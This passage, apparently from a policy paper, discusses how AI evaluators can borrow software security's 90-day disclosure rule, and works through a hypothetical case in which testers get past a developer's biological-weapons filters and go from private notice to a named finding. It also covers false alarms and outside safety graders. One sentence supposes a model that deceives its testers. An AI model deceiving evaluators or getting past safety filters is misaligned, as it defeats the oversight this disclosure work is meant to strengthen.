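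Candour may also change little if the company can ignore the findings that result. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had privately told the bank's managers about many of its weaknesses, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time, and depositors did not know about the warnings.

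The FRONTIER Act's penalties might preserve some candour. The bill would fine a developer for refusing access, misleading officials or breaking its own safety framework. It would not fine a developer because an evaluator found the framework inadequate, so an engineer could often admit that a safeguard was weak without exposing the company to a penalty. But the company could also leave the weakness in place, unless the danger was imminent or later regulations required a repair. When no repair was required, the published report would be the main pressure on the company, and its effect would depend on how much the developer had redacted and who read the rest.

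## Deadlines, escalation rules and the division of roles

Most AI evaluators cannot order a developer to fix a problem, but they can tell it in advance when they will publish. Software security researchers have for years reported flaws privately, given the company a fixed time to fix them, and then published whether or not it has done so. An AI evaluator could follow a similar timetable, with changes for problems that no software update can solve. It could also leave some public criticism to organisations that don't depend on developers for access.

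### The 90-day rule in software security

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company responsible before telling the public. The best-known rules come from Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own.

1. The team sends the company a detailed private report that states the deadline.
2. The company has 90 days to make a repair available to users.
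3. If it does so, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the repair, which gives users time to install it.
4. If the company commits to a repair within 14 days after the deadline, the team may wait for it.
5. Otherwise the team publishes after 90 days, although no repair exists.
6. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days instead of 90.

A company can't delay publication by saying it won't fix a flaw. The team publishes the details with its own assessment of the company's answer, and says this practice has led companies to examine its reports more carefully.

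The team's researchers had let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade before adopting deadlines. Companies took over six months to repair many flaws and never repaired others. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a repair. The 14-day grace period that the team introduced in 2015 helped. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since then, companies repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period.

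These are the team's own figures, and companies may have become quicker at repairs for other reasons. An independent study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), supports the claim that publicity speeds up repairs. It found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A company with a 2 per cent chance of releasing its patch on a particular day would have a chance of nearly 5 per cent once the flaw was public. But the study measured the effect of disclosure, whereas a deadline is supposed to work before anything becomes public.

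### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it publishes the company's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). It gives no technical details. The main purpose is to alert other companies that build the product into their own and have to pass on the repair, such as a phone maker that uses another firm's chips. Willis admits that the announcement may bring unwelcome attention to companies with no such customers.

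The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 reports within the deadline and six past it. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest dated from March. Google employees were publicly recording that their employer was late. A fixed date makes this easier because nobody has to decide whether Google deserves to be named. It would also help an AI evaluator resist the temptation to stay silent to protect its access.

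The early announcement is harder for AI evaluators to copy. Willis can argue that nobody is surprised or alarmed to hear that software contains flaws, but if an evaluator announced that it had reported a serious safety problem in a company's next model, newspapers might treat the announcement as a verdict before the company had answered. An evaluator should therefore wait for the company's reply unless such announcements become routine.

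### Proposals for AI

People who find flaws in AI products often don't know where to send them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of disclosure policies, examined 264 AI companies and found that 64 per cent had a channel for reports, but only 18 per cent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports and that forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Someone who finds a trick that works on several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately.

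Longpre and other researchers argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. Their later system, FLARE-AI, lets people send one form to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. It covers far more than security holes. Drawing partly on the 2025 work, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if the policy is only implicit. This definition clearly includes broken filters. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) had also proposed extending the disclosure procedure used by security researchers to flaws in general, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres and legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

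Such systems mainly help people who test products already on sale. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a coordinator inside the US government to handle dangerous abilities, including those that testers find before release. Developers and researchers would report to the coordinator, which would pass important findings to agencies able to prepare defences before the findings became public. In one example, the government and developers use a model's hacking ability to strengthen critical infrastructure.

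Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks and slow down repairs. If five agencies receive a finding and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent.

A government can also keep a finding secret for too long. Chinese rules described in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) have required companies since September 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar researchers from publishing details until a repair is available, so a company that never repairs a flaw could keep the details from its users indefinitely. An AI evaluator that notifies a government should keep its own publication date.

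### Where the comparison fails

Project Zero can test most products without the maker's permission, so an angry company can't stop it from examining the next version. An evaluator of unreleased models relies on the developer for access, so it needs the developer to accept the deadline in the contract, before either side knows the results.

Some problems also have no known fix. A developer that skipped a promised test can run it, and one that made a false announcement can correct it in a day, which makes a 90-day deadline far too long. But if a model deceives its testers, the developer may not know how to stop it, and a strict deadline could encourage a superficial change that only makes the deception harder to detect.

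When the right remedy is to stop a training run or cancel a release, the evaluator can set a deadline for the decision. For example, the developer would have a week to say whether it will stop, who decided and why. The evaluator can't assume that the developer's own rules will force a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger limits.

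Publishing the details of a flaw is riskier for AI models than for ordinary software. Google Project Zero argues that releasing details of an unrepaired software flaw rarely helps attackers much, because the flaw is usually only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill to build. A prompt that gets past an AI filter may need no further work, since anyone can copy it. An evaluator should therefore publish the result but withhold the prompt. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompt, so the evaluator should ask another qualified body to confirm the result before publishing it.

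### A case from private notice to named finding

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example disproves the developer's claim about its biological-weapons filters and finishes its work on 1 March 2027. The developer plans to release the model on 30 April. Their contract lets the evaluator publish 90 days after its private notice or on the release date, whichever comes first, so the developer has 60 days before the evaluator can publish.

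| Date | Step | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Private notice to the developer | A second tester has repeated the attack | The evaluator's head of testing |
| 15 March | The developer's reply | Test results that contradict the finding, or a dated plan for a repair | A reviewer at the evaluator who did not run the tests |
| 31 March | Notice to a government | The attack still works after the evaluator has checked the reply, and the possible harm is serious | The evaluator's director |
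| 15 April | Public statement that an issue is unresolved | Dated letters, and no repair that has passed a new test | A panel with no responsibility for relations with the developer |
| 30 April | Named finding | A test of the release version, outside confirmation and the developer's comments on a draft | The same panel |

The notice of 1 March describes the attack and sets a test for the repair, such as a fresh team failing to get past the filters in ten working days. The test would be much harder to agree on later, with the release approaching. The notice also contains a request that the developer withdraw its claim about the filters by 15 March unless it can show that the claim is true.

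On 12 March the developer replies that the evaluator tested an early version without the final filters. This is a reasonable objection, so the evaluator asks for the final version and repeats the attack on it. The attack succeeds after three days. If it had failed, the reviewer would have closed the case and the developer would never have been named. The developer promises improvements but gives no date and leaves the announcement on its website.

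On 31 March the director notifies a government institute and sends the developer a copy of the notice. The institute may know of a similar weakness at another company, or have a good reason to want more time. The contract allows one delay of up to 14 days if the government requests it in writing, and the evaluator must later disclose the delay. If the evaluator had found attackers already using the technique on another of the developer's products, it would have told the government on the first day and shortened the public deadline to seven days.

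The statement of 15 April names the developer and the model. It says that the evaluator reported a serious problem on 1 March, that the problem is unresolved, and that the evaluator will publish its finding on 30 April. It does not mention biological weapons or filters. A hospital about to buy the product can now ask the developer what the problem is, or wait two weeks for the finding. The panel only has to decide whether a verified repair exists, not whether the developer has behaved badly. This is a lower standard than the Red Cross applies before it condemns a government, which is appropriate because the statement reveals much less.

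The developer receives a draft of the full finding on the same day and has ten working days to comment. If it repairs the filters and they pass the new test, the evaluator reports this in a short public note. If the developer postpones the release, nobody outside is exposed yet, so the evaluator can wait until 30 May, when the 90 days end.

If the developer releases the model unchanged, the evaluator publishes the model's name, the claim about the filters, the three days it took to defeat them and the developer's reply, but keeps the prompts secret. The evaluator can also make a limited finding about the developer's conduct without seeing internal records, because the letters show that the developer knew of the evidence from 1 March and left its claim in place. The letters do not establish what the developer knew when it first made the announcement.

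### False alarms and the right of reply

Careful testers can still raise false alarms, especially when serious problems are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 assessments involve a serious problem. If the tests catch 90 of these and raise false alarms in 5 per cent of the other 900, then 45 of the 135 alarms are false, or one in three.

Suppose an evaluator has found 90 real problems and 45 false alarms, and a second team confirms 90 per cent of the real problems and only 20 per cent of the false alarms. That leaves 81 real problems and 9 false alarms, so the share of false ones falls from one in three to one in ten, but the evaluator also drops nine real problems. The second team has to work independently, because it will probably repeat the first team's mistake if it uses the same faulty test setup.

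False alarms hurt the evaluator as well as the developer, because a company that postpones a release needlessly will take the next warning less seriously, and so will its customers. Evaluators should therefore require stronger evidence the more public a warning is. They can reasonably send a private notice on evidence too weak for a named finding, since the developer may be able to explain the result in an afternoon.

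The developer should have a right of reply, partly because it knows its own product best and may spot an error that two outside teams have missed. It should be able to correct facts, ask the evaluator to remove dangerous details, and have a response of reasonable length published with the finding. Failing to answer should not delay publication. If the evaluator later finds that it was wrong, it should publish the correction as prominently as the original finding.

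### Organisations that can name companies without access

Some organisations criticise AI developers by name without testing unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

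SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

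| Company | Overall grade in the AI Safety Index | SaferAI's score for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34 per cent |
| OpenAI | C | 33 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20 per cent |
| Meta | D+ | 21 per cent |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D- | No framework to rate |
| xAI | F | 16 per cent |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | No framework to rate |

An institute that depended on these companies for access would find it hard to publish a table like this. The Future of Life Institute depends less on access. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not answer this one but still received a grade.

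The Index also rewards openness, whereas AISI's named reports have mostly covered the American companies that gave it access. Anthropic leads the ranking partly because it publishes more than its rivals, and companies that disclose nothing lose marks. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor safety, so a careful but secretive company may get an unfairly low grade.

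Organisations that don't need access can still have other interests. The Index's 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A neutral evaluator could not mark a company down for disagreeing with it about policy. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then gave it the third-highest score of the 12. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

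The two ratings are not fully independent of each other either. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on its evidence, although different people assign the grades. If both criticise the same framework, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### What outsiders cannot see

SaferAI rates what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, despite a commitment to share results. They could catch this because the document was supposed to be public, but they could not have known if a company had published one and left out its worst result.

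Vague promises are hard to police even in public. Many frameworks say a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so if the company carries on, outsiders can't show that it broke its word.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also couldn't have discovered the broken filters before 30 April. It would have seen only the developer's announcement, and might have given the company credit for it.

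### Keeping the two roles apart

Evaluators with access and organisations without it can do different jobs. METR can examine a company's internal systems while the Future of Life Institute gives the same company a poor grade, and METR isn't accountable for the grade. This works only if they don't share confidential information with each other.

Suppose an evaluator working inside a company privately tells one of the Index's reviewers that managers ignored a warning, and the company's grade falls. The company suspects a leak and restricts what every outside evaluator can see. The Index can't print the evidence, so readers can't check the grade, and other companies may refuse to answer its next survey for fear of what else the reviewers have heard.

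A leak from the grader to the evaluator would also do damage. If the evaluator learned that a bad grade was coming and hinted to the company that more access might prevent it, the company would reasonably conclude that it could trade access for a better grade. The evaluator would also be using private engagement to threaten the company on the grader's behalf.

There are few experts, and people move between testing companies privately and grading them publicly. One of the Index's seven reviewers, David Krueger, was a founding research director at AISI. The Future of Life Institute states this in his biography and says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Such experience is useful in a reviewer, but requiring former evaluators to wait before grading companies they have tested would protect them from suspicion. Project Zero has a comparable barrier inside Google. Normally only its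 members and a few engineers working with them can see its reports on other companies' products before publication.

Information can still pass between the two roles in public. Once the evaluator announces on 15 April that a problem is unresolved, the Future of Life Institute can take this into account in its next grades without receiving any secrets. It can also mark down companies that refuse to sign contracts with a publication deadline.

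But an evaluator with access can't leave all the naming to others. Until the release, only the evaluator, the developer and the government institute knew that the filters had failed, so the Index could not have warned the public before then.
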